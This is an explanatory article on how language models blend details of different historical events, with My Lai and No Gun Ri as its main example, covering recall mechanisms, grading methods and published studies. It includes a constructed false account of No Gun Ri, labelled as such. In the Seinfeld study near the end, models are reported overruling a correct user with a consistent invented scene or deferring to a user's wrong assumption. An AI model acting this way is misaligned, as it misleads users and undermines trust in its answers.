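# How language models blend details from distinct historical events into one false account

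## How a language model stores and recalls a fact

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. After its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, it can answer questions about the people, places and events in that writing, often without looking anything up. Some of its wrong answers are invented, while others contain details that are true of something else, such as the year of a different battle or the death toll of a better-known massacre. A *blend* is an account of one event that contains a detail false of that event but true of another identifiable event.

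A language model could easily blend two killings of civilians by American soldiers, one at My Lai, Vietnam, in 1968 and the other at No Gun Ri, Korea, in 1950. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder for his part in the My Lai killings. A model that places Calley at No Gun Ri has attached a real fact to the wrong event. Understanding how that could happen requires a rough picture of how a model recalls a fact.

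### From text to numbers and back

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each, while unusual names take several. For example, the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*). In *next-token prediction*, the model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

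During training, an automatic procedure compares these predictions with real text. It then adjusts the model's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its computations, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Nobody enters facts one at a time, and the model has no table of events and dates to inspect.

The computation starts by replacing each token with its *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) that the model learned for that token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the vector for a token at a given layer is its *hidden state*. Each layer keeps the old hidden state and adds two updates to it:

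$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

In this equation, $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The update $a$ comes from the layer's *attention heads*, which copy information from one position in the text to another. The update $m$ comes from its *MLP layer* (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position's hidden state separately. Many researchers think the MLP layers hold much of the model's factual knowledge. The 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama-2 has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers, according to *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

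After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. The probabilities must add up to 1, so if something in the prompt raises the logit of "1968", the probability of "1950" falls even if the logit of "1950" stays the same.

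Attention also moves information in only one direction, from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In "The No Gun Ri massacre took place in the year", the model therefore computes its hidden states for "No Gun Ri" without access to the later words, which indicate that a date should follow.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Researchers usually write a stored fact as a triple of *subject*, *relation* and *attribute*, such as (My Lai, year, 1968). A test prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model must supply the attribute. For example, the model should complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

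A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can recall from its weights alone, with no document to consult. Facts can also be supplied in the *prompt*, the text that the model receives, for instance by pasting in an encyclopedia article. A model can blend events in either case, but the remedies differ because a model that misreads an article had the correct details in its prompt, while a model working from its weights had only what it retained from training.

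### Recall in three steps

The standard account of how language models recall facts stored in their parameters comes from experiments by Geva and colleagues at Google and Tel Aviv University. They tested two early open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 short factual prompts each. They switched off one part of the computation at a time and measured how much worse the model performed.

The model first enriches the subject: its early layers add information associated with the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token (such as the "Ri" of "No Gun Ri"). To measure this, Geva and colleagues translated that hidden state back into vocabulary tokens, took the 50 highest-scoring ones, and counted how many occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share of these tokens came close to 50% in the later layers. For the average of the subject's raw embeddings, before any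 layer had acted, it was about 4% in GPT-2. Switching off a run of early MLP layers cut the share in GPT-2 by about 88%, whereas switching off attention cut it by less than 30%, so most of the enrichment seems to come from the MLP layers.

In the second step, the relation reaches the last position, where the model will make its prediction. When the researchers stopped that position from getting information from the words outside the subject, the probability of the right answer dropped by 35–45%. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest drop at later layers. The request for a year therefore arrives before the information about the event.

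In the next step, extraction, attention heads in the upper layers read the subject's enriched hidden state and carry the requested attribute to the last position. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention update in at least one layer already had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31% for MLP updates. Before extraction, the right attribute ranked, on average, about 1,000th among tokens in the subject's hidden state, so the heads were not just passing along the most prominent token. In 30% of the GPT-2 extractions, the researchers also found a head that held the fact itself, with weights that linked the subject to the attribute.

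Blending might begin in the enriched hidden state, which contains many associations. Some of these may not be true of the subject. Geva and colleagues give one example from GPT-2, its hidden state for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia. The top tokens include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". If No Gun Ri's hidden state similarly contains many associations with My Lai, an attention head that extracts a death toll could extract the wrong one.

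That is a conjecture, though, and the 2023 experiments cannot settle it. Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the models completed correctly, so they described successful recall, and failed recall may or may not work the same way. They also scored only the first token of a short answer, such as the owner of Beats Music, and a contested death toll is much less clear-cut.

### What later work has added

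Most later findings refine this account. In April 2026, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* described a version of it as the canonical picture. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) agrees with the older work on timing. Across four model architectures, the relation became the controlling influence at the last position in the middle layers, and the particular subject did so only in late layers. Later work gives less support to the account's orderly sequence of layers. According to *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), enriching a subject for one particular attribute takes several necessary steps in layers that need not be adjacent, and the model can skip many of the layers in between.

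The components that matter most for recalling a fact also vary between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) scrambled the subject's embedding with noise, restored one component at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. The early MLP layers mattered most in GPT and Llama models, as expected, but the early attention layers mattered most in Alibaba's Qwen models. A second test did not support the Qwen result, since corrupting those attention layers did little harm. The researchers attributed this to the test being too weak, and when they blocked the layers' output entirely, attention again mattered more. The DeepSeek model they tested also showed the Qwen pattern, but it is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its larger R1 model, so it adds little independent confirmation.

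A model may store facts less separately than a list of triples suggests. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, working mainly with synthetic facts, found that a subject's attributes were stored as overlapping vectors. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) argues that recall combines several mechanisms, each adding some support to the candidate answers, rather than relying on a single lookup.

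Many facts hold only at a certain time, such as who leads a country. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined how a year in the prompt selects among such competing facts in four open models, and found two parallel routes. In one, the year changes the subject's hidden state before extraction. In the other, information from the year goes directly to the last position, where MLP layers turn it into a preference for the answer that fits. The competing facts in that study all concern a single subject, whereas a blend combines facts about two, so the study does not establish whether a date in the question helps keep two events apart.

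All of these experiments need access to a model's weights, which the makers of the strongest commercial systems do not publish. Outside researchers therefore cannot check whether those systems recall facts in the same way.

### My Lai and No Gun Ri

| | My Lai | No Gun Ri |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 March 1968 | 26–29 July 1950 |
| Place | Son My village, Quang Ngai Province, South Vietnam | Railroad bridge about 100 miles southeast of Seoul, South Korea |
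| Main US unit | C Company, 1st Battalion, 20th Infantry | 2nd Battalion, 7th Cavalry |
| Victims | Villagers | Refugees |
| Deaths | At least 175 (US Army inquiry); 504 (Vietnamese government) | No official US figure; 163 named dead or missing (South Korean committee, 2005); about 400 (survivors) |
| Legal outcome | One conviction, in 1971 | No prosecutions |
| Widely known since | 1969 | 1999 |

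Death tolls for the My Lai massacre differ partly because they cover different areas. The Army's inquiry, led by Lieutenant General William Peers, relied on American testimony. Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report* gives the inquiry's estimate as at least 175 to 200 dead in the subhamlet of My Lai itself, perhaps 90 more killed by a second company nearby, and possibly over 400 in the whole village. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *William Calley Jr. and the My Lai Massacre* reports that the Army's criminal investigators counted 347 dead, while the Vietnamese counted 504. The Vietnamese count includes a neighboring community, according to the ABC News obituary *William Calley, who led the My Lai massacre that shamed US military*.

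Of the 25 men charged, only Calley was convicted. He was found guilty of the premeditated murder of 22 people on 29 March 1971, according to the International Crimes Database's *United States v. William L. Calley Jr*. He was sentenced to life, which the commanding general of Fort Benning cut to 20 years. According to Quimbee's *Calley v. Callaway*, the Secretary of the Army later cut the sentence to ten years. Calley spent about three years under house arrest.

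The official record gives no death toll for No Gun Ri. The joint American and South Korean *Statement of Mutual Understanding* (PBS NewsHour, 2001) acknowledges that US soldiers killed or injured an "unknown number" of refugees, and mentions an unverified Korean count of 248 killed, injured or missing. A 1999 Associated Press investigation by Choe, Hanley and Mendoza made the killings widely known. Survivors told the reporters that 300 people died at the bridge and 100 in an air attack just before. Veterans who had been near the bridge generally put the dead at about 200.

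Nobody stood trial for the killings. According to CBS News, the Army's 2001 report called them "not a deliberate act" and found no way to hold individuals responsible after five decades. That judgment remains contested. In *The Massacre at No Gun Ri*, Hanley and Mendoza (2007) reported that the Army admitted it had found, but left out of its report, an ambassador's letter describing a policy of shooting approaching refugees.

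The two events also appear together in the same articles. The 1999 investigation compares No Gun Ri with My Lai, citing experts in military law who knew of no other large-scale killing of noncombatants by US ground troops in the 20th century's major wars. A model trained on such articles processes the two names and their death tolls within a few lines of each other.

Some errors about these events come from the sources rather than from blending. *No Orders Issued to Kill No Gun Ri Refugees, Report* (Gilmore, 2001), a Pentagon news story, gives 248 as the number killed, when that figure also includes the injured and missing. In the International Crimes Database, the summary of Calley's case includes a pardon by President Nixon, but the dated history of the case does not. A model that repeated either claim would be reproducing a mistake it had learned.

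The following account is a blend, constructed for illustration. No model produced it.

> In late July 1950, early in the Korean War, soldiers of the US 7th Cavalry Regiment opened fire on South Korean refugees at a railroad bridge near No Gun Ri. Within a few hours they had killed 504 civilians, most of them women, children and old men. An American helicopter pilot who saw the killing landed to help the villagers. A court-martial later convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering 22 people.

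The first sentence is correct. The few hours, the 504 dead, the pilot (Hugh Thompson, who reported the killings to his superiors) and the conviction all come from My Lai. Anyone who looks up Calley will see that the account mixes two events. The wrong death toll is much harder to notice, because the true number at No Gun Ri is unknown and the survivors' figure of about 400 is fairly close to 504. Women, children and old men made up most of the dead in both places, so that detail is accurate whichever event it came from.

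## What counts as blending two events

The writer of a constructed example, such as the one that places Calley at No Gun Ri, knows where every wrong detail came from. Someone checking a language model's actual answer may see that a date is wrong, but still has to work out whether the date belongs to another event and, if so, whether the match is a coincidence.

To make the earlier definition exact, suppose a model gives the value $a$ for relation $r$ of a target event $T$, for instance 1968 for the year of No Gun Ri. The claim is a blend if

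$$a \neq r(T) \quad \text{and} \quad a = r(S)$$

for some other event $S$, the source event, that the checker can name. Two further conditions keep out look-alikes. The question or the surrounding text has to make clear which event $T$ is, and the prompt must not already attach $a$ to $T$.

A detail is harder to call false when its true value is unknown. The death toll at No Gun Ri is unknown, for example, so 504 counts as false only because it matches none of the competing counts.

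The definition describes a model's output, whatever the cause. A model might give 1968 for No Gun Ri because its stored facts about My Lai interfered, because someone had already confused the two on a web page, or because it guessed. All of these count as blends, which makes the number of blends hard to interpret.

The nearest research term is *amalgamated hallucination*, "hallucination" being the usual word for a model's plausible but false statements. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use it for false statements that a model produces by mingling true ones. In their notation, two true facts share a condition $A$: $AB \to C$ and $AD \to E$. Let $A$ be "the year of the massacre by American soldiers at", $B$ My Lai, $C$ 1968, $D$ No Gun Ri and $E$ 1950. If $A$ drowns out $D$, the model answers $C$, and No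 Gun Ri moves to 1968. (The paper's definition prints $AD \to E$ as the false statement, but that is one of the two true ones, and its error measure correctly counts $AD \to C$.)

The term covers more than blends. In one of the paper's examples, a model lists Yoshua Bengio, a man, among outstanding female AI scientists, which involves no second event. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses the term even more loosely, for any failure to combine several facts or conditions given in a single prompt. The everyday word *conflation* means treating two things as one, which is too strong for many blends, since a blend may consist of one wrong year in an otherwise correct account.

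### Errors that resemble blends

Some wrong details belong to no real event. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's response to a request for a museum label about a significant Soviet industrial accident of 1957. The researchers had in mind the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded and contaminated villages in the Urals. The prompt did not name Kyshtym, so another real accident might have been a fair answer. The model instead described a dam breach on the "Nyadverka River" that killed hundreds. The researchers call this a fictional narrative, and it counts as *invention* unless someone finds a real dam disaster that it matches, which would make it a candidate blend.

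The same paper is mainly about a different error, the repetition of a *revisionist narrative*. Soviet officials who spoke about Kyshtym called it a small industrial accident. A model that repeats this is wrong about Kyshtym, but it has not added details from another disaster. Ortu and colleagues collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions in a dataset called HistoricalMisinfo, and wrote a factual and a revisionist summary of each. They prompted five mid-sized models about every event in 11 formats, such as a textbook chapter, a debate or a social media post. Three other language models judged whether each response was closer to the factual summary.

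The failure rate on this test ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B with neutral prompts, and from 80.7% to 96.9% when the prompts asked for the revisionist version. Most of the failures under neutral prompts left out or softened the worst of what had happened, or treated both versions as equally valid. Few of them stated the revisionist version as fact.

These percentages don't measure how often models blend events. The judges are instructed not to fail a response for giving a higher death toll than the factual summary, and to overlook missing dates, so an account of No Gun Ri that gives My Lai's death toll of 504 could pass. A response could also fail for using euphemisms even if all its figures are right.

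A model can confuse two events that share a name without blending them. "Bloody Sunday" can mean the shootings in Dublin in 1920 or those in Derry in 1972. If a user who means Derry asks only what happened on Bloody Sunday, and the model accurately describes Dublin, the answer is about the wrong event but is not a blend. The model would be blending the two events if it dated the Derry shootings to 1920.

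Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral Testing*, measured a simpler kind of confusion, between things that share a name. They used 49 ambiguous names, such as Apple and Amazon, and asked six models for a property that fits only one meaning, such as Apple's founding year. The models answered 80% correctly on average. Adding the type to the prompt ("company Apple") raised this to 90.5%, cutting errors by about half. Accuracy was 85.4% for the meaning a model favored and 74.5% for the other. Newer models may well do better. Researchers have a separate measure, D-FActScore, for biographies that merge two people with the same name.

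A disagreement between sources can also look like a blend. If one model gives 347 dead at My Lai and another gives 504, they are repeating different counts of the same massacre. Someone who checks against only one count will mark the other as an error, and may then look for a second event that the number came from, although there isn't one.

Finally, the user may have mixed the two events. If someone asks how many people Calley killed at No Gun Ri and the model answers "22", it has accepted a *false premise*. The model should have corrected the question, but it was the user who placed Calley at No Gun Ri.

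### The Jonestown transcript

These distinctions are harder to apply to a real conversation. Jonestown was a settlement in Guyana run by the Peoples Temple, an American religious movement led by Jim Jones. On 18 November 1978, gunmen from the settlement killed Congressman Leo Ryan at a nearby airstrip as he was leaving with defectors. More than 900 people died in Jonestown that day in a mass murder and suicide.

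The online archive Alternative Considerations of Jonestown and Peoples Temple published Casey Strain's *AI Creates New Jonestown Fictions* in its November 2025 report. In it, Strain poses as a high school student and asks ChatGPT about Jonestown. The answers become inaccurate once he asks for specifics.

| ChatGPT's claim | What the record has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There was an escape attempt in October 1978 | Strain: none; tape summaries from that month mention runaways | Undecidable |
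| About 15 people took part | 15 or 16 residents left with Ryan on 18 November | Undecidable |
| They fled into the jungle but were caught and returned | This happened to two boys about five months earlier | Undecidable |
| Patricia Parks was one of them | She left with Ryan on 18 November | Blend |
| She later spoke about her experiences | She died on 18 November | Undecidable |
| John Victor Stoen, a child, was reported missing in 1977 | His parents were in a custody dispute with Jones and knew where he was | Invention |
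| Timothy Stoen, his father, died in 1977 | He was alive in 2025 | Invention |
| The Guyanese army visited because of reports of abuse | Strain: no such visits; Ryan came for that reason | Undecidable |

Strain supplied the month of the escape when he asked, "Was there an escape attempt in October of 1978?" He was thinking of a recorded meeting at which Jones threatened people who ran away, and he is sure that nobody tried to escape that month. If he is right, ChatGPT accepted a false premise and built on it. But the archive's *Q380 Summary*, which describes a tape from mid-October 1978, mentions members so unhappy that they had "attempted to run away". On another tape from the same weeks, Jones talks about runaways, and the archive's editors ask, "who ran away?" Neither summary dates the attempts, but ChatGPT may have been right that somebody tried.

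The number 15 seems to come from the group that left with Ryan. The archive's *Who accompanied Congressman Leo Ryan on his trip to Guyana in November 1978?* names 16 residents, and Vacaville Magazine's *Escaping Jonestown*, a profile of the survivor Thom Bogue, gives the number as 15. Strain read an earlier mention of "about 15" as a garbled reference to 11 other people, who had left on a supposed picnic. Because 15 is a round number and could refer to either group, nobody can say which one it came from, or whether it came from either.

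The capture also has a possible source. According to the FBI's *Serial 1562-3*, the record of an interview from December 1978, Bogue and his friend Brian Davis had run into the bush about seven months before. Guards caught them, brought them back and put them in leg irons. The similarity is weak evidence that ChatGPT assembled its October escape from the boys' capture, the size of Ryan's group and the month in the question, because people who flee a jungle settlement usually run into the jungle, and failed escapes usually end in capture.

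Parks is a much better case because a name is specific. She belonged to a group of about that size that tried to leave, and she died when the gunmen fired on its plane. None of these sources puts her in a group that was caught and brought back in October, so the claim is a blend whether or not anyone else escaped that month. The detail that she "later spoke about her experiences" is harder to trace to a particular person. It might be true of one of the five other members of the Parks family who left with her, or of almost any survivor.

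ChatGPT gave Timothy Stoen's death in 1977, in circumstances that "raised concerns", as an example of deaths in Jonestown before November 1978. The death appears to be invented. Rebecca Moore, who helps run the archive, confirms in *Artificial Intelligence Depictions of Jonestown* (2025) that Stoen was "alive and well". The archive's *Who Died in Jonestown Before 18 November 1978?* counts eight deaths there from August 1977 on, all natural. One of them, that of Jones's mother, was in 1977, but it doesn't otherwise match ChatGPT's account. ChatGPT more likely carried over the surname and the year from its previous answer, which was about Stoen's son.

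All this comes from one user's conversation with the free version of ChatGPT, accessed through the search engine DuckDuckGo, and Strain does not give the model version. He went in disliking AI, and Moore thinks the bot picked up his tone. Its first answer listed the online *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Wikipedia as sources, so some of the errors may have come from misreading web pages rather than faulty recall. One clear blend in one conversation shows that the error occurs outside the laboratory, but not how often.

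### Matches by chance

As with the coincidence of 1977, almost any wrong year will match some event if the list searched is long enough.

Suppose a model knows nothing about when an event happened and picks a wrong year at random from the 20th century. A checker compares it with a list of $K$ similar events, whose years are also spread evenly over the century. The probability that at least one of them matches is

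$$c = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100}\right)^{K}$$

The chance of a coincidental match is 18% for a list of 20 events, 39.5% for 50 and 87% for 200. Rounded death tolls make a match more likely. If tolls from 100 to 1,000 are rounded to the nearest hundred, there are only ten possible values, so a list of 20 events will contain a match for a random toll about 88% of the time.

Now suppose the model gives 100 wrong years, and 50 of them match something on a list of 50 events. It looks as if half the errors came from other events. But pure guessing would have produced about 40 matches. If a share $b$ of the errors really did come from events on the list, and the rest match at the chance rate $c$, the observed match rate is $m = b + (1-b)c$, so

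$$b = \frac{m - c}{1 - c} = \frac{0.50 - 0.395}{1 - 0.395} \approx 0.17$$

The honest estimate is 17 errors out of 100, not 50.

Naming the source event before looking at the answers makes chance matches much rarer. A random year matches one particular event only about 1% of the time, so even ten matches in 100 errors would be hard to attribute to chance. Requiring two details from the same event also reduces chance matches. If both the year and the month must match, and months are random too, the chance rate for a list of 50 events falls from 39.5% to about 4%.

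A model's guesses are not spread evenly. If a model has no information about an event except that it was a wartime massacre, it will guess war years, and so will match other wartime massacres more often than the formula predicts. Researchers can get a better baseline from the model's own errors by pairing each wrong answer with the source event named for a different, comparable question and counting the matches. Matches in the original pairings beyond this baseline are better evidence of blending.

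Psychologists make a similar correction when they study *memory conjunction errors*, in which people "remember" a combination of parts from different memories. Devitt and Foster (2025), in *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks*, showed people words such as "snowman" and "sandcastle" and later asked whether they had seen "sandman". Younger adults wrongly said yes to 47% of such recombined words. They also said yes to 32% of entirely new words, so recombination might explain the other 15 percentage points. These errors resemble blends, but that doesn't show that they share a cause, since even human false memories that look alike may have different causes. Devitt and Foster gave the same people two other tests of false memory, and after a correction for the tendency to say yes, younger adults who made more errors on one test did not make more on the others.

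## How often models blend events, and how this is measured

No one seems to have published a figure for how often language models blend historical events. The available figures measure related errors, such as how often models get an event wrong in any way, or how often they merge two people who share a name. Some standard grading methods would also mark a blend as correct.

### Checking claims one at a time

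A long answer tends to contain both true and false statements, so researchers usually grade it in pieces. In the best-known method, FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, one language model splits a text $y$ into a list $A_y$ of short statements. Another then looks for support for each statement $a$ in a reference work $C$, usually Wikipedia:

$$FS(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

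The bracket equals 1 if the reference supports the statement and 0 if it doesn't, so the score is the share of supported statements. Each statement is checked independently.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed how a false biography can score 100%. They asked Meta's Llama-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has at least two men of that name, an Olympic swimmer (1936–2022) and a football coach (1894–1970). The model wrote about a single man, and six of its statements compare with the two articles as follows:

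| Statement | True of the swimmer | True of the coach |
|---|---|---|
| Born on 19 February 1936 | Yes | No |
| American | Yes | Yes |
| Competition swimmer | Yes | No |
| Olympic medalist | Yes | No |
| Died on 16 December 1970 | No | Yes |
| Died at Stanford University Hospital | No | Yes |

Every statement is true of one Hanley or the other, so the FActScore is 6/6, but a reader would wrongly believe that Hanley was a swimmer who died at 34.

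Chiang and Lee's replacement, D-FActScore (the D is for "disambiguation"), first sorts the statements into groups $A_{y,i}$, each containing the statements that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best fits each group, and checks the whole group against that person's article, $C_i^*$:

$$D\text{-}FS(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{i} \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C_i^*]$$

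All six statements about Hanley fall into one group, which best matches the swimmer. The two statements about Hanley's death don't match the swimmer, so the score is 4/6, or 67%, the same score Chiang and Lee give for the full paragraph. If the model had written separately about two men called Hanley, the statements would have formed two groups and received no penalty.

To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people share, and gave each model five Wikipedia passages to write from. Hired annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. Llama-13b-chat averaged 94.8% on FActScore but 78.4% on D-FActScore, and Tulu, another open model, averaged 91.9% and 83.2%. ChatGPT's average was only about six points lower on D-FActScore, mainly because it tended to write a separate biography for each person.

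The paper's abstract reports a loss of over 10% for four open models, but its tables show losses of between 2 and 11 points when all 500 names were scored automatically. The automatic scoring is lenient, though. On the Llama biographies that people also scored, it showed a drop of 9 points, while the annotators found a drop of 16.

These findings concern namesakes in older models that were given the passages, whereas most historical events have distinct names. Even checking each statement separately would catch the error in "504 people died at No Gun Ri", because the statement names the event. But the sentence about Calley's conviction in the constructed account of No Gun Ri is true on its own. It is misleading only because it appears in that account, so a checker will catch the error only if whoever splits the text into statements adds "for his part in the killings at No Gun Ri".

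Two more papers try to restore the missing context. *Molecular Facts* (2024) adds just enough to each statement to identify its subject, which made checks of biographies with ambiguous names more precise. The added context can be wrong. In an example from *DnDScore* (2024), a true statement about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera failed its check after the rewriting step inserted the name of a different Mexican wrestler. *DnDScore* therefore gives the checker both the original and the rewritten statement.

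Statements can also be true of the right subject and still add up to a false story. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had a model retell the same events in the wrong order. They measured how well graders could tell the true summaries from the false ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore got 50, and the best existing grader, GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text at once, got 64. The false summaries aren't blends, because each draws on only one story, but a grader that misses a reversed sequence of true statements has the same weakness that let the false Dick Hanley account pass.

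### How accurate models are about events

The study closest in subject to My Lai and No Gun Ri is *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026), which audited what chatbots say about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. In September 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard 74 questions in each of three languages (English, Ukrainian and Russian) and collected 666 responses. Two coders compared these with answers the researchers had drawn from the work of Western and Ukrainian historians.

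Even the best combination of chatbot and language was fully accurate only about half the time. Accuracy seems to have increased with an event's fame. The chatbots were usually right about Babyn Yar, where the established count is around 33,000 Jews killed in September 1941, but did worse on the pogrom in Lviv and the massacre in Liubar the same year. Answers about atrocities against Ukrainians were generally the least accurate, and ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers when asked about them in Ukrainian.

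The audit measures accuracy rather than blending, because its coders recorded whether an answer agreed with the historians but not where a wrong detail might have come from. The paper mentions wrong dates and wrong numbers of victims, the errors most likely to be blends, but doesn't trace any of them to another massacre. The errors it describes more fully seem less likely to be blends. ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000 for the September 1941 deaths at Babyn Yar, which includes the right figure. Bard produced the false claim that the Lviv pogrom was the only time Ukrainians had taken part in killing Jews, and some answers quoted witnesses who never existed.

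These were also 2023 chatbots, and each answered each question only once per language. Larger tests of event recall use somewhat newer models. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on more than 23,000 question-and-answer pairs about events between 2015 and April 2025, in 22 countries and worldwide. For 12 of the countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, for places such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Leaving out events since 2023, which some models had not been trained on, hardly narrowed the largest gap. For events before 2023, average accuracy rose with a country's GDP (a rank correlation of 0.73).

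A newer model did not necessarily do better on older events. GPT-4.1 scored 14 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-4o, over the whole set, but only 2 points higher on events before 2023. Most of its lead came from more recent training data.

*HistoryBankQA* (Mandal, Khandelwal and Gupta, 2025) tested models on dates in ten languages, using more than 10 million events from Wikipedia. GPT-4o gave the exact date for 48.8% of the English questions, and Meta's much smaller Llama-3-8B for 12%. The questions are hard, and many are about album releases or politicians' terms of office, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model dates a famous massacre.

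One HistoryBankQA task comes close to measuring blending. It tests whether a model can date the previous edition of a recurring event, such as the Iranian legislative election before the one in 2008. GPT-4o answered 82.5% of these questions correctly in English. A wrong answer could easily be the year of another election in the series, which would make it a blend. However, Mandal and colleagues report only the accuracy, and with an election every four years, a year guessed at random would be an election year about a quarter of the time.

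Models from 2026 do much better, at least on school history. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on three years of the Polish school-leaving exam. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored over 96%, while the students averaged 44.1%. Six of the models scored 2.3 to 10.8 points lower on Polish history than on world history, but the difference was negligible for the top two. Published exam papers may have been in the training data, which would inflate the models' scores.

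Among the remaining errors in that study, Trzoss and colleagues describe a common kind they call "temporal disorientation", in which an answer includes the right people or ideas but puts them in the wrong period or order, especially in questions about communist Poland. Some of these may well be blends. To find out, someone would have to look for the event each misplaced detail belongs to.

In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, the historian Jordan Sand (2026) describes asking three chatbots what a Japanese girl, "Setsuko S.", had written in her diary about Saipan, the Pacific island that American forces captured in 1944. She was 16, lived in the Japanese countryside, and had read about the battle in a newspaper. Her family printed the diary privately and it isn't online, so the right answer was that the chatbot had no information about what she wrote. DeepSeek said more or less that,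 but ChatGPT invented quotations.

Sand got an answer from Google's Gemini Pro in which Setsuko was a typist on Saipan itself and her diary opened with the words "Now begins our cave life." He searched for the phrase and found it in popular accounts of the battle, which quote it from the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier. Sand could establish that the answer blended two diaries only because he had translated Setsuko's himself and the soldier's line was distinctive enough to search for.

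### Choosing the likely wrong answer first

An easier method is to choose a fact that has a tempting wrong answer, ask a model about it many times, and count how often it gives that answer. In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It* (July 2026), the blogger shubhamg did this with a scene from the sitcom *Seinfeld*.

In the 1995 *Seinfeld* episode "The Beard", Jerry is dating a police officer and is too embarrassed to admit that he watches the soap opera *Melrose Place*. He ends up taking a lie-detector test. His friend George, a habitual liar, tells him, "It's not a lie if you believe it." An easy mistake is to say that George took the test.

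The study began when shubhamg remembered the scene correctly and Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's flagship model, made that mistake while trying to correct him. He wrote down his predictions and grading rules before putting the question to several Claude models without web access. He sometimes asked directly who takes the test, and sometimes sent his original message, typos included, which correctly assumed it was Jerry.

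| Model | Wrong when asked directly | Wrongly corrected the messy message |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 1 of 180 | 19 of 30 |
| Opus 5 | 7 of 90 | 2 of 30 |
| Fable 5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 36 (declined every time) | 0 of 36 |

Opus 4.8 evidently had the fact, since it almost never missed the direct question, but in 63% of the messy trials it overruled a user who was right. A test with only tidy questions would have found almost nothing wrong with it. The last column can hide the opposite problem. Sonnet 4.6 never had the answer, but it shows no errors there because it went along with whatever the user had assumed.

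With only thirty trials, the measured error rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 78% for Opus 4.8 and 2% to 21% for Opus 5. These intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is real. Fable 5 made no errors with the messy message, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 11%.

When Opus 4.8 got the scene wrong, it changed other details to match. In the original reply, George is dating a police officer named Gwen and takes the test, so someone else has to give the advice, and Jerry coaches him with a line that is really George's. The account is consistent, so a reader can't find the error by looking for contradictions. Opus 5 made the mistake less often, but when it did, its version of the scene was much the same.

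Only part of that rewrite is a blend in the strict sense. Gwen is a real character, Jerry's girlfriend in an episode three seasons later, so the model put a name from one story into another. shubhamg doesn't report that George's lie-detector test comes from another episode. There, the model swapped two roles within a single scene, which is a different error, though it may have a similar cause.

A grader built around one expected mistake can misjudge others. The original grader was a simple program that searched for "Jerry" and "George" and took whichever name came first as the answer. Sonnet 5's mistakes were about two other characters, Elaine and Kramer, in invented plots that it assigned to real episodes. Its replies mentioned Jerry only to say that he was the wrong character, so the program marked 12 of 13 wrong corrections as right. It also marked some correct answers as wrong, for instance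 when a reply named George to rule him out. shubhamg discarded the program's verdicts and had the answers read individually, mostly by Claude models, with his own spot checks. A count of blends that checks for only one source event would likewise miss any detail from a second.

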